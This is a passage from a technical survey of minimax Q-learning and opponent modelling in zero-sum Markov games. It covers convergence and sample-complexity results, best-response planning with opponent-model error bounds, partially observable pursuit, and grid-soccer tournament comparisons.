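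In other undiscounted games, value iteration converges, but slowly. For the four-square game with γ = 1, each sweep replaces the estimate v with −1/(2 + v). Starting from 0, the estimates are −1/2, −2/3, −3/4, −4/5 and so on, approaching the true value of −1. The error after k sweeps is 1/(k + 1), so reducing it to 1% takes 99 sweeps and reducing it to 0.1% takes 999. With a contraction, going from 1% to 0.1% would take only 50% more sweeps.

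Littman and Szepesvári also point out that when γ = 1, updating entries one at a time, as in learning from samples, may lead to a wrong answer even if updating them all together could lead to the right one. They extend their result to undiscounted decision processes that are sure to end whatever policy the decision-maker follows. The four-square game is not sure to end, because both players may wait forever.

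*Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning* (Anderson, Darken and Hespanha, 2025) proves convergence for undiscounted, deterministic turn-based games in which all rewards stop after a finite time. The learner starts with every entry at 0 and sets α = 1, so each target replaces the old entry.

The proof works backwards from the end of the game. In such a game, play cannot return to any state from which the players might still collect rewards, so one can list these states in an order in which every move leads further down the list. Entries for the last state are correct after their first update, entries for the state before it are correct after their next update, and so on up the list. If every move in every state keeps recurring, the whole table is exact after a finite number of updates. Starting at zero matters only for states that play can return to, because any value there can satisfy the equation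 V = V, so a wrong starting value could persist.

### How long learning takes

*Finite-Time Analysis of Minimax Q-Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Lee, 2023) gave the first bound on the error of minimax Q-learning after a finite number of steps, almost thirty years after the algorithm was introduced. Lee treats the error in the Q-table as a switching system, a concept from control theory. The error follows one linear rule while the same actions look best, and switches to another when they change. Lee bounds this error above and below by the errors of two simpler systems and shows that both settle near zero, so the Q-table's error does too.

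Lee assumes a constant learning rate α and rewards between −1 and 1. He also assumes that each observation is drawn independently, with positive probability for every combination of state and actions. This is a stronger exploration condition than the earlier one, because in actual play each state depends on the one before. Lee describes the training opponent as one that explores without interfering and starts to oppose the learner only after training.

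The bound on the expected error after k steps has a part that shrinks exponentially with k and a part that does not shrink at all:

27 d_max n √α / (d_min^1.5 (1 − γ)^2.5)

Here n is the number of table entries, and d_max and d_min are the highest and lowest probabilities of observing any one entry. The remaining error comes from noise that a constant learning rate never averages out. A smaller α reduces this error but slows the exponential part, whose rate depends on 1 − α d_min (1 − γ).

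The bound is useless for estimating how long training should last. In a game with 19,000 equally likely entries and γ = 0.9, reducing the constant part of the error to 0.1 requires a learning rate of about 2 × 10⁻²³, and the rest of the error then takes about 10²⁸ steps to fade. The required number of steps grows with the fourth power of the number of entries. For ordinary Q-learning with a simulator, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives a sharp figure proportional to the number of entries. Most of the difference probably comes from the method of proof rather than a weakness in the minimax rule.

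Lee's proof is for games with alternating turns, which need no linear program. He says that the same analysis works for simultaneous moves with minor adjustments, but does not carry it out.

Gautam and colleagues avoid a permanent error by decreasing the learning rate roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of steps. For their method, which modifies the usual target, they derive a sample count proportional to 1/ε² for an error of ε, so halving the error takes four times as much data.

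Neural networks add a source of error that more training cannot remove. Fan and colleagues divide the error of Minimax-DQN into two parts. One falls geometrically with the number of rounds, because each refresh of the target network completes roughly one sweep of value iteration. The other, which they call statistical error, arises because the data are limited and the network cannot represent the Q-values exactly.

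The proof applies to a simplified algorithm that draws independent observations instead of reusing a replay memory, works with large batches, and uses networks whose weights are mostly zero. In a real training run, the observations come from the learner's own recent games, so the result is more a reason for the design of Minimax-DQN than a guarantee for any particular trained network.

### How much data any method needs

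Much of the recent theory concerns the minimum number of observations needed to solve a zero-sum game by any method. The usual setting is an undiscounted game of H steps, with S states, A and B actions for the two players, and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. The goal is a pair of policies from which neither player could gain more than ε by switching, which limits the exploitability of each policy to 2ε.

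The table gives the rates, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method or limit | Observations | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the game, then solve it | S × A × B × H⁴ / ε² | simulator |
| Q-FTRL | S × (A + B) × H⁴ / ε² | simulator |
| Lower limit for every method | S × max(A, B) × H⁴ / ε² | simulator |
| ME-Nash-QL | S × A × B × H⁴ / ε² | self-play |

Chen and colleagues present the first three. All three assume a simulator that the learner can query for any state and pair of actions. The learner then does not need an opponent to explore, which removes the obstacle that minimax Q-learning faces in actual play.

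The most direct method samples every combination equally often, builds an approximate game and solves it by value iteration. The number of samples it needs grows with the product A × B. For Q-FTRL, that number grows only with the sum A + B, because each player keeps track of its own actions and treats the other's as part of a changing environment. Q-FTRL also chooses adaptively which combinations to sample. With 100 actions per player, the product is 10,000 and the sum is 200. The sum is never more than twice the larger of A and B, so Q-FTRL is essentially as good as any method can be. Minimax Q-learning cannot match this, because it has to visit all A × B entries in each state at least once.

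ME-Nash-QL, from *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is closer to minimax Q-learning. It learns through self-play, without using a simulator or building a model of the game. But its rate holds only once the number of samples exceeds S × A × B × H¹⁰, which is 1.9 × 10¹⁴ for a game with 760 states, five actions per player and ten steps. That is about ten thousand times the 2 × 10¹⁰ samples that the rate alone would give for ε = 0.1.

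All of these methods either choose both players' actions or observe them. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) studies discounted games in which each player sees only the state, its own action and its own reward. Minimax Q-learning could not perform its update under these conditions. In Zhang's algorithm, each player keeps a policy and a value estimate for every state, and the value estimates change only after play has visited all the states again. This gives each policy time to adjust before its payoffs change.

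If both players use the algorithm, the total they could gain by switching policies after t steps falls at least as fast as t^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier guarantee of this kind was slightly worse than t^(−1/9). The bound applies to the policies in use at each step, whereas many other results cover only an average of past policies. Convergence is still slow, since halving the bound takes about 16 times as many steps.

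Zhang assumes that play gets from any state to any other in a bounded expected number of steps, whatever fixed policies the players follow. This rules out many pursuit games. The four-square game violates the assumption even if it restarts after every capture or escape, because play never leaves the first state if both players always wait.

Zhang's algorithm also has a property that minimax Q-learning lacks. If the opponent's policy converges, the algorithm's reward approaches that of a best response to the opponent's final policy. In principle, the same learner can find a safe policy when it plays against a copy of itself and still exploit a predictable opponent.

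### When learning stops early

In a large game, the learner can visit only a small fraction of the states before training ends. For a single decision-maker, this may not matter much. Anderson and colleagues consider a Q-table that satisfies the Bellman equations on some set of states, and a final policy that never leaves that set. The policy may not be optimal, because a better one might leave the set, but the Q-values correctly predict its return.

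With two players, this prediction can fail. The opponent may find a move that takes play outside the set, to states where the entries are still initial guesses and the learner's policy is arbitrary. The final Q-values then do not bound what the opponent can gain. The learner also cannot detect the problem from its table, which may have stopped changing long before.

Anderson and colleagues propose "opponent-informed exploration", which gives a weaker guarantee that is feasible in large games. The designer lists policies for each side that the other side should be safe against, such as rules of thumb from expert players. Each training episode is a complete game between one of the following pairs, in rotation:

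- a listed policy for the first player and the learner's current policy for the second
- the learner's current policy for the first player and a listed policy for the second
- the learner's current policies for both

Training ends only when new episodes reach no new states and the Q-values stop changing. At that point, none of the listed policies can take play out of the visited states, and the equations hold for the moves these policies make there. Each final policy therefore earns at least its Q-value against every opponent on the list. This guarantee does not cover other opponents, and a different policy might protect better even against the listed ones.

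The test used Atlatl, a war game on a hexagonal grid in which red and blue units move, shoot and try to hold urban areas. Players take turns, and each unit can act once per turn, so a player makes several moves in a row. The chosen scenario has around a billion states. Atlatl comes with heuristic policies, some of them hard to beat, and the list contained 16 for each side.

Anderson and colleagues first trained without the list, using tempered exploration, in which the learner chooses actions at random but favors those with high Q-values to varying degrees. Blue's final policy earned at least its Q-value against all 16 heuristics, but red's earned less than its Q-value against some of them. With opponent-informed exploration, both sides earned at least their Q-values against every heuristic. Training met the stopping rule after about 500,000 episodes, which took about 20 minutes on a laptop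 processor at 2.5 milliseconds per episode.

Combining the two kinds of exploration for two or four million episodes preserved the guarantee and brought the rewards closer to the Q-values from unprotected training. The protected policies remained more cautious, which Anderson and colleagues attribute partly to training time spent on the heuristics instead of on wider exploration.

The learner was tested against the same sixteen heuristics it had trained against, so the experiment confirms that the stopping rule is achievable in a game of this size and that the guarantee holds in practice, but it provides no evidence about other opponents. A designer using this method therefore has to know something about how opponents act, which the minimax criterion was meant to make unnecessary.

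## Planning a best response to a known opponent

Opponent-informed exploration needs a list of policies that the opponent might follow. If the list contains only one policy and the opponent follows it, the planner faces an ordinary Markov decision process instead of a game.

### Averaging the opponent out

Suppose the planner knows σ(o|s), the probability that the opponent takes action o in state s. It can then average over the opponent's actions in both the rewards and the transitions:

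R_σ(s, a) = Σ σ(o|s) R(s, a, o)

T_σ(s, a, s′) = Σ σ(o|s) T(s, a, o, s′), both summed over the opponent's actions o

*Multiagent Learning in the Presence of Agents with Limitations* (Bowling, 2003) gives the transition formula for any number of other players with fixed policies, and lecture notes from MIT show how to average both transitions and rewards over the opponent's actions. The resulting Markov decision process has the same states as the game, but only the player's own actions. Value iteration solves it by taking the largest Q-value in each state, without a linear program. The player does not need to randomise, because every Markov decision process has a deterministic optimal policy.

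In the four-square pursuit game with γ = 2/3, consider an evader that runs north with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise waits. If the pursuer steps into one exit while the evader waits, the evader leaves by the other. The pursuer's three actions then have these Q-values at the start:

- east: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−2/3) = −0.5
- south: 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × (−2/3) = −0.7
- wait: 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × (2/3)V = −0.1 + 0.6V

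Starting from V = 0, value iteration gives −0.1, −0.16, −0.196 and so on, approaching −0.25. The pursuer's best response is to wait at every step, because moving first opens an exit to a patient evader and discounting reduces the loss from a late escape. The minimax policy earns −0.5 against the same evader.

### Opponents with a memory

The reduction requires the opponent's action probabilities to depend only on the current state. If they also depend on the last k steps, the planner can restore the Markov property by adding those steps to the state, but the number of states grows quickly with k. In a small grid navigation game, Bowling counts 73 decision points for a player without memory, 84,264 for a player that remembers one step, and about 10⁸ for a player that remembers two.

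*Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) proves that a planner facing an opponent with a fixed length of memory always has a deterministic best response with the same length of memory. This no longer holds if the planner knows the possible opponent types, as in a tournament, but not which one it faces. The best response may then need more than any fixed amount of memory, since the planner has to work out from the whole history which type it is probably facing. It is also hard to compute.

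Memory can also be useful when the player knows that the opponent's policy is stationary but not which policy it is. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) looks for strategies that stay within a small margin of optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. In some games no memoryless strategy achieves this, but a strategy with a two-state memory does.

### What a best response gains and risks

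Let b be a best response to σ, π* a minimax policy, and v the value of the game. Then

min over σ′ of U(b, σ′) ≤ v ≤ U(π*, σ) ≤ U(b, σ).

The left-hand term is the security level of b, which cannot exceed v because v is the highest security level of any policy. The minimax policy earns at least v against every opponent, including σ, and by definition no policy earns more than b against σ. For the evader that usually waits, the four numbers are −1, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.25. The security level of b is −1 because the evader can run on the first step.

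If σ is a minimax policy, U(b, σ) equals v, so the planner gains nothing from knowing σ, but b may still earn less than v against a different opponent. For example, every action of the pursuer earns −0.5 against the minimax evader, so "always east" is a best response, but its security level is −1.

The risk can be much larger than the gain. Bowling describes the card game Goofspiel, in which two players each hold cards numbered 1 to 13 and bid for a third set of the same cards, turned up one at a time. Both bid in secret, the higher bid wins the upturned card's value in points, and both bids are discarded. The best response to an opponent who bids at random is to match the upturned card, which wins by 28 points on average.

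But an opponent who foresees this can bid one higher every time and give up only the 13. It collects cards 1 to 12, worth 78 points, and wins by 65. The game is symmetric, so its value is zero.

### A worked comparison

Uther and Veloso's table of two moves and three replies shows how much error a best response can tolerate. Treat its entries as final payoffs, and suppose that the opponent plays A 20% of the time, B 30% and C 50%. The first move then earns

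0.2 × 500 + 0.3 × 150 + 0.5 × 375 = 332.5

on average. The minimax mix is the one that the linear program found, with probability 10/19 on the first move.

| Player's policy | Payoff against 20/30/50 | Security level |
|---|---|---|
| First move | 332.5 | 150 |
| Second move | 270 | 175 |
| Minimax mix | 302.9 | 292.1 |

The best response is the first move, and knowing the opponent's policy gains the player about 30 points. If the opponent switches permanently to B, the first move earns 150 points while the mix still earns 292.1, so relying on that knowledge loses the player about 142 points.

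Suppose the opponent usually follows the known policy but plays B instead on a fraction ε of occasions. The first move then earns 332.5 − 182.5ε and the mix earns 302.9 − 10.8ε. Both earn about 301 at ε ≈ 0.17, where B's share has risen from 30% to 42%. For larger ε, the second move is the best response.

The same figure applies if ε is the planner's doubt about the whole model, so a planner should prefer the mix if it assigns a probability above about one in six to meeting an opponent that always plays B. If the opponent shifts towards A or C instead, the first move yields more than predicted, because it yields more than 332.5 against either reply.

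### When the opponent model is wrong over many steps

In a longer game, one unexpected move can lead to unexpected states and change the rest of play. To bound the resulting loss, let δ be the largest error of the opponent model in any state, measured by total variation distance. This distance is the share of probability that would have to move between actions to make the model correct. In the example above, the break-even shift of B from 30% to 42% is an error of 0.12.

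Imagine playing the same policy in two copies of the game, one against the modelled opponent and one against the real one. As long as the two games are in the same state, one can coordinate the opponents' random choices so that they pick the same action with probability at least 1 − δ. Until they first disagree, the two games can run identically. If γ is read as the chance that play continues after each step, the probability that they disagree before play ends is at most

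δ + γ(1 − δ)δ + γ²(1 − δ)²δ + … = δ / (1 − γ(1 − δ)).

After a disagreement, the rewards may differ by as much as the game allows. The predicted return of a policy can therefore be wrong by at most this share of the range of possible returns, which runs from getting the lowest reward at every step to getting the highest. With γ = 0.9, the prediction can be off by up to 9% of the range if the opponent model has an error of 1%, and by up to 34% if the error is 5%. With γ = 0.99, an error of 1% allows the prediction to be off by up to 50%.

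In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) prove a bound for errors in the rewards and transitions of any decision process. Applying it to the errors caused by a wrong opponent model gives the same formula. Their bound improves on the older simulation lemma, which in effect counts new errors at every step even after play has diverged from the model's predictions. For the opponent model, the older bound is δ/(1 − γ) of the range, which gives 50% when the new bound gives 34%. In *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) derive a bound of the older kind directly for opponent models.

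The new bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, because the prediction error equals the bound when an unexpected move ends all further reward.

A planner that optimises against the wrong opponent model can fall short of the true best response by up to twice the model's error in estimating a policy's value. Lobel and Parr argue that the model may overrate the policy it recommends and underrate the best policy, each by the full error. With γ = 0.9, the planner could thus lose up to 69% of the range of possible values if the model error δ is 0.05, and all of it if δ is 0.12. The minimax guarantee does not depend on δ.

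These are worst cases, and many errors reduce the payoff far less. For example, the pursuer that expects the evader to run with probability 0.1 always waits. If the evader actually runs with probability p, this pursuer earns −3p/(1 + 2p), which is −0.25 at p = 0.1 and −0.43 at p = 0.2. Its advantage over the minimax policy disappears at p = 0.25, so it can underestimate the probability of running by up to 15 percentage points before minimax becomes the better choice.

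Zhang and colleagues use their analysis to decide how long a learner should rely on each opponent model in simulated play. The learner uses the most accurate model for k steps and a model with twice the error for about k/2 steps. After that, it asks the real opponent what action it would take. This is possible in joint training, but in a real pursuit the evader is unlikely to reveal its actions.

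### When the opponent's location is hidden

So far the planner has seen the whole state. If it cannot see where the opponent is, it has to keep a belief, which is a probability for each possible position. The model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and the planner's policy depends on the belief instead of the state. After taking action a and receiving an observation z, it updates the belief b as follows:

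b′(s′) ∝ P(z | s′, a) Σ b(s) T_σ(s, a, s′), summed over the previous states s

The sum uses the opponent's policy to project the belief forward one step, and the factor in front gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

For example, suppose a pursuer is in square 1 of a corridor with squares numbered 1 to 4, and thinks the evader is equally likely to be in 2, 3 or 4. The evader moves one square away from the pursuer with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays, except in square 4, where it always stays. The pursuer, which can see only its own square, steps into square 2. Before it looks, the probabilities for squares 2, 3 and 4 are 0.07, 0.33 and 0.60. It sees nobody, so it rules out square 2, and the other two probabilities rise to 0.36 and 0.64.

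The evader in this example resembles the target in Tag, a standard test problem for planning with beliefs. A robot chases a target around 29 cells and can see it only when both are in the same cell. The robot receives a reward of −1 for each move, +10 for a successful tag and −10 for a failed one. *Perseus* (2011) describes the target as moving away from the robot but staying put with probability 0.2. According to *DESPOT* (2016), a good policy uses this behavior to push the target into a corner. Such a policy is a best response to a target that moves this way, and it might fail against one that doubles back.

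Planning over beliefs is much harder than planning over states. Tag has only 841 combinations of positions, and a planner with full sight would need just one action for each. Without full sight, the planner has to choose actions for infinitely many possible beliefs. Looking ahead is also hard, because the belief depends on everything the planner has done and seen. With five actions and two possible observations per step, there are 10¹⁰ different histories after ten steps.

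The expected reward of a fixed plan is an average over the possible positions, weighted by the belief, so it is a linear function of the belief. The value of a belief is the maximum of these linear functions at that belief. A planner can therefore find good plans at a sample of beliefs and use them at nearby ones. *Perseus* used 10,000 sampled beliefs for Tag.

*Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) uses the LaserTag problem, in which the robot receives eight noisy distance measurements at each step. The opponent moves along one axis with probability 0.4, moves along the other with probability 0.4, and stays put with probability 0.2. These probabilities are fixed, although the paper describes the opponent as adversarial. Results on problems like this show how well a planner copes with uncertainty about a known opponent's location, but not how it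 would fare against an opponent that reacts to its policy.

Solving a similar problem as a game leads to different behaviour. In *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods* (2024), a pursuer and an evader move on a plane, and each observes only which quadrant the other is in. The computed policies are highly random. The paper interprets this randomness as deception that a POMDP planner could not choose. A planner with a fixed opponent model gains nothing from deception, because the modelled opponent does not change its policy in response.

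Worst-case planning is also possible when only the pursuer's view is limited. *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Horák and Bošanský, 2016) extends value iteration to games in which the evader always knows the pursuer's position. The method provably converges to the value of the game. The value again depends on the pursuer's position and belief about the evader, and it has the same piecewise linear structure.

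### Knowing only the goal

When the evader is hidden, the planner needs σ to infer the evader's current position from past observations, because the belief update contains σ, as well as to predict its next move. Knowing that the evader wants to escape is not enough to determine these probabilities.

Suppose instead that the evader in the corridor is equally likely to take any available move, including staying put, and that the players can pass each other. If the pursuer again sees nothing after the same step, it should assign probability 0.50 to the evader being in square 3, 0.36 to square 4 and 0.14 to square 1, which is behind the pursuer. Under the earlier assumption, the evader was most likely to be in square 4 and could not be behind the pursuer, even though its goal was the same.

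*R2PS* (2025) has to make this choice for pursuers that know where an evader started but may later lose sight of it. One version of its policy tracks the set of positions where the evader could be, which requires no assumption about how the evader moves. But when this set is large, a belief over the positions makes the pursuit more effective. Without prior knowledge of the evader's policy, *R2PS* assumes that the evader is equally likely to move to each neighbouring position.

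The resulting method makes two inconsistent assumptions about the evader. When the pursuers choose a move, they assume that the evader will make the worst reply for them from any given position, and they average the results using their belief about where it is. But they compute that belief as if the evader moved at random. This is a practical compromise, and the method is provably optimal when the pursuers can see everything, because the belief then plays no role. The guarantee does not extend to an evader that has been out of sight and can exploit the pursuers' uncertainty about its position.

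Assuming that the evader is rational would not determine its policy either, as the four-square game showed. The planner has to add an assumption about the evader's behaviour, such as how often it makes mistakes or which exit it prefers.

### Two criteria for a learner

A learner could also estimate the opponent's policy during play. Bowling and Veloso (2001), in *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games*, propose two criteria for learning alongside other learners:

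- Convergence: the learner's policy eventually settles down.
- Rationality: if the other players' policies settle down, the learner's policy becomes a best response to them.

Rationality here means only that a learner converges to a best response if its opponent's policy becomes stationary. It does not require good play against an opponent that keeps changing, and it is different from the assumption of a rational opponent that leads to minimax. If two learners meet both the rationality and convergence criteria when they play each other, each ends with a best response to the other's final policy. In a zero-sum game, both have therefore learned minimax policies.

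Minimax Q-learning meets the first criterion but not the second. If both players explore enough, it learns the minimax policy regardless of the opponent's habits. Against an opponent that plays 20/30/50 when not exploring, it would therefore keep earning about 302.9 when about 332.5 was available.

Uther and Veloso's opponent-modelling Q-learning keeps the same table of Q(s, a, o) as minimax Q-learning but also counts how often the opponent takes each action in each state. It uses these frequencies as the opponent's policy σ, both to choose its action and to calculate the value of the next state. If the opponent's policy is fixed and the learner keeps exploring, the frequencies approach the true probabilities, and the learner approaches a best response. Actions the opponent never takes have zero weight, so their untested Q-values don't affect either calculation.

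Except when exploring, this learner always picks a single action, so it cannot settle on a random policy. Bowling and Veloso compare it with fictitious play, an older method in which each player responds to how often the other has chosen each action. In zero-sum games those frequencies converge to a minimax solution, but the players' current choices need not. In matching pennies, for example, two such players would each show heads about half the time in the long run, but anyone who knew the counts could still predict their next moves.

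Bowling and Veloso's algorithm, WoLF policy hill-climbing, adjusts its policy quickly while losing and slowly while winning. They proved it is rational, but their evidence for convergence came from experiments. Ozdaglar and colleagues (2021) later developed a form of Q-learning for zero-sum Markov games that is provably both rational and convergent. It also doesn't require observing the opponent's actions or knowing that the game is zero-sum.

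Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: a critical survey*, object that the two criteria leave out the longer game the learners are playing. A learning rule is a strategy in that game, and an opponent may choose its actions to influence what the other player learns. An evader could run north until a rational learner always goes east, and then turn west. The rationality criterion does not cover this case, because the evader's policy has not settled.

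Shoham and colleagues prefer to ask which learning strategy is best against a specified class of opponents. They point to the Trading Agent Competition, where teams considered how rival programs might behave but did not compute equilibria. Answering their question requires more knowledge of the opponent than minimax Q-learning does, but less than planning against a known opponent, because the designer must know what kinds of opponent to expect but not which policy the next one will follow.

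## Tournaments in grid soccer

Littman (1994) made the first controlled comparison of minimax Q-learning with a learned best response, using a simplified game of soccer. Later researchers changed the training opponents, let both players keep learning during the test, or used games whose exact value they could compute. Minimax Q-learning does well in some of these experiments and badly in others, mostly because the experiments measure different things.

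### Littman's four policies

Two players stand on different squares of a 4×5 grid. On each turn, each chooses to move north, south, east or west, or to stand still, and the game carries out the two moves in random order. A player who takes the ball into the correct goal scores a point. Both players then return to their starting squares, and one of them gets the ball at random. If a player tries to enter the other's square, the move fails and the player standing there gets the ball, so a good defender stands where the attacker wants to go.

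This rule makes predictable attackers easy to stop. Littman describes a position in which a clever defender can block any deterministic attacker forever. An attacker that chooses at random between standing still and moving south will eventually find an opening.

Littman trained four policies for a million steps each, two with minimax Q-learning and two with ordinary Q-learning. For each algorithm, one learner trained against a player that moved at random, and the other trained against a second learner using the same algorithm. The random player's policy never changes, so the Q-learner that trained against it was learning a best response to a fixed opponent.

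He then froze the policies and tested each against three opponents:

- the random player
- a hand-built deterministic player with simple rules for scoring and blocking, which beat the random player in 99.5% of games
- a "challenger", a new Q-learner that had trained for a million steps against that particular frozen policy

Each match lasted 100,000 steps. Every step had a 10% chance of ending the game in a draw, which replaced the discount factor of 0.9. The table gives the percentage of completed games that each policy won, with the number of completed games in brackets.

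| Opponent | Minimax, trained on random | Minimax, trained on own kind | Q-learning, trained on random | Q-learning, trained on own kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 99.3 (6,500) | 99.3 (7,200) | 99.4 (11,300) | 99.5 (8,600) |
| Hand-built player | 48.1 (4,300) | 53.7 (5,300) | 26.1 (14,300) | 76.3 (3,300) |
| Own challenger | 35.0 (4,300) | 37.5 (4,400) | 0.0 (5,500) | 0.0 (1,200) |

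All four policies beat the random player almost every time, so the best response's advantage shows only in the number of games completed. The Q-learner trained on the random player scored about every 9 steps, while the minimax policies needed 14 to 16. Littman's explanation is that the minimax policies choose moves suited to an ideal opponent, even if they were trained only against a random one.

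The same Q-learner did badly against other opponents. It lost almost three quarters of its games to the hand-built player and never scored against its challenger. Littman attributes both Q-learners' zero scores mainly to their deterministic attacks, since every such attack in this game has a perfect defence.

### What the percentages leave out

The numbers of completed games do not include draws. With one step in ten ending in a draw, each match must have had about 10,000 of them. Counting a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0 gives these approximate averages per game:

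| Opponent | Minimax, trained on random | Minimax, trained on own kind | Q-learning, trained on random | Q-learning, trained on own kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Hand-built player | −0.01 | 0.03 | −0.28 | 0.13 |
| Own challenger | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.35 | −0.11 |

Because the draws replace discounting, these averages also roughly estimate the expected discounted reward from the start of a game, the quantity the minimax criterion applies to.

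By this measure, the learned best response earned 0.11 more than the better minimax policy against the random player, and 0.28 less when each faced its own challenger. If these were the only two possibilities, the chance of meeting the random player would have to be above about 70% for the best response to be the better choice.

The other Q-learner looks much better here than its 0% suggests. It could not score against its challenger, but it conceded only 1,200 goals in 100,000 steps. Its average loss was close to those of the minimax policies, and it did better than them against the other two opponents.

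Littman was somewhat surprised by this policy's success, because training two Q-learners against each other has no mathematical justification and both may stop improving too early. He examined the policy and found that it had by luck learned a perfect defence against the hand-built player, while the other Q-learner had happened to learn an unsuitable strategy. He thought that a slightly different opponent would have reversed the two results. Results against the hand-built player are therefore a poor guide to how these policies would do against other competent opponents.

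### Why the minimax policies lost to their challengers

The game is fair, so a minimax policy should win at least half of its completed games on average against any challenger. The policies that won 35.0% and 37.5% were therefore not minimax policies. Littman attributes this to a million steps being too few for convergence.

The size of the table makes this plausible. A million steps over 19,000 entries is about 53 updates per entry, compared with 263 for ordinary Q-learning, and Littman's rapidly falling learning rate gave the later updates little weight. Littman suggests that the minimax learner trained against another minimax learner did slightly better because a strong opponent keeps play in the important parts of the game. But each policy came from a single training run, so the small difference could also be chance.

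The challengers' results give only a lower limit on exploitability, because each challenger was a Q-learner trained for a million steps, and a better one might have won more. Using the rules of the game to plan a best response to the frozen policy would have found the true worst case, and this is easy with only 760 states.

### Later versions of the game

*Combining No-regret and Q-learning* (2019) describes soccer as a common early test for learning in Markov games. It shrinks the field to 2×4 squares, with the two end columns as goals. Other versions change the rules for collisions or the chance of a draw, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

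Frénay and Saerens kept the 4×5 field for their tests of QL2, the method that replaces the linear program with small policy adjustments. But they measured performance against a single reference player, which they had trained by minimax Q-learning against a random player. They trained each algorithm for a million steps, stopping every 50,000 steps to play 1,000 games against the reference player, and averaged the results over ten runs. These are the approximate final scores, where 1 means winning every game and −1 losing every game:

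| Algorithm | Trained on random | Trained on own kind |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Minimax without randomising | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Minimax Q-learning | 0 | 0 |
| QL2 | 0 | 0 |

The learner in the second row also assumes the worst reply, but it always picks the same action in a given state instead of randomizing. This put it at a disadvantage, which training against better opponents did not remove. Q-learning did improve with a better training opponent, as it had in Littman's experiment.

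Frénay and Saerens conclude that minimax Q-learning and QL2 both learned optimal policies, but a score of zero is weak evidence for this. The game is symmetric, so a minimax learner should on average draw with a reference player trained the same way, however well or badly both play. Littman's policy from this kind of training lost 65% of its completed games to a challenger.

Even a perfect reference player would not reveal every weakness in a policy. In the four-square game, for example, the minimax evader does not exploit a pursuer that always goes east. Finding a policy's worst case requires an opponent that adapts to that policy.

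Researchers have also varied the training opponent. In a 6×9 version of soccer, *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) found that learners improved most slowly when they trained against randomly chosen past versions of themselves, apparently because they played many games against weak opponents. Gautam and colleagues have the opponent choose whichever action the learner's network currently rates as worst for the learner. This keeps the opponent strong by the network's estimates, but the opponent may never try a reply that the network wrongly rates as harmless, so such errors can go uncorrected.

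### When both players keep learning

In Littman's tests, the policies could not adapt to their challengers. Uther and Veloso let both players learn throughout their experiments, which they wrote up in 1997 and published as a technical report in 2003. Their game, Hexcer, is soccer on a hexagonal grid with six possible moves. The ball starts loose, and the first player to reach it picks it up. If both players try to enter the same cell, one chosen at random succeeds and takes the ball if either player had it. The game ends when the ball enters either goal, and own goals count for the opponent.

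Uther and Veloso had each pair of algorithms start with no knowledge and play 100,000 games, and they repeated every match 20 times. They treated the first 50,000 games as a test of learning speed and the rest as a test of final ability. All players chose a random action 5% of the time. The players also used a constant learning rate so that they could keep up with a changing opponent.

One competitor was opponent-modelling Q-learning, which weights the opponent's replies by how often the opponent has used them. Another was prioritised sweeping, which counts how often each action leads to each next state, calculates Q-values from those counts, and starts its updates with the states whose inputs have changed most.

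A font error scrambles the digits in the tables of the online copy of the technical report. The percentages below come from decoding those digits. When decoded, the two halves of each match add up to within two games of the printed total.

| First player vs second player | First player's wins, games 1–50,000 | First player's wins, games 50,001–100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax Q-learning vs Q-learning | 27% | 45% |
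| Minimax Q-learning vs opponent modelling | 32% | 43% |
| Q-learning vs opponent modelling | 40% | 41% |
| Minimax Q-learning vs prioritised sweeping | 6% | 12% |
| Q-learning vs prioritised sweeping | 11% | 12% |
| Opponent modelling vs prioritised sweeping | 13% | 16% |

All the differences are statistically significant at the 1% level except the early lead of opponent modelling over Q-learning, which varied widely between repetitions.

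Minimax Q-learning lost every match but improved in the second half of each. It struggled partly because it learned slowly. With six moves per player, its table has six times as many entries as ordinary Q-learning's. Untried replies also keep its estimates low, even with Uther and Veloso's correction. *Efficient Use of heuristics for accelerating XCS-based Policy Learning in Markov Games* (2020) also criticizes the algorithm for updating the value of only one state at each step. A later variant, Minimax-Q(λ), also updates the entries for earlier steps of the same game.

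Minimax Q-learning also lost its main advantage when its opponents could keep learning. At any given time, an ordinary Q-learner rates one action highest, but that action changes as its estimates change. Uther and Veloso argue that its moves therefore come to resemble a good random mixture. They agree with Littman that an explicit mixture is still better when a player stops learning but its opponent continues.

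The minimax guarantee applies only to a correct policy, so these defeats do not contradict it. Hexcer is symmetric, so a minimax policy should roughly break even at worst. The scores of 45% and 43% suggest that the learner had not reached such a policy after 50,000 games, although its constant learning rate and random moves would also have made it lose some games.

### Why opponent modelling did well

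Opponent modelling does not need evidence about replies the opponent never uses. It also exploits the opponent's mistakes, which are common early in training. Uther and Veloso's main explanation is that it detects changes in the opponent's behaviour faster than a Q-learner can revise its table.

In the example with replies A, B and C, the opponent has chosen them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time after ten visits to the state, and the first move looks best. If the opponent then switches permanently to B, three more visits are enough to make the second move look better. The learner does not have to retry the second move because it already has an estimate of how that move does against B. An ordinary Q-learner would have only one number for each move, and both would be out of date once the opponent changed.

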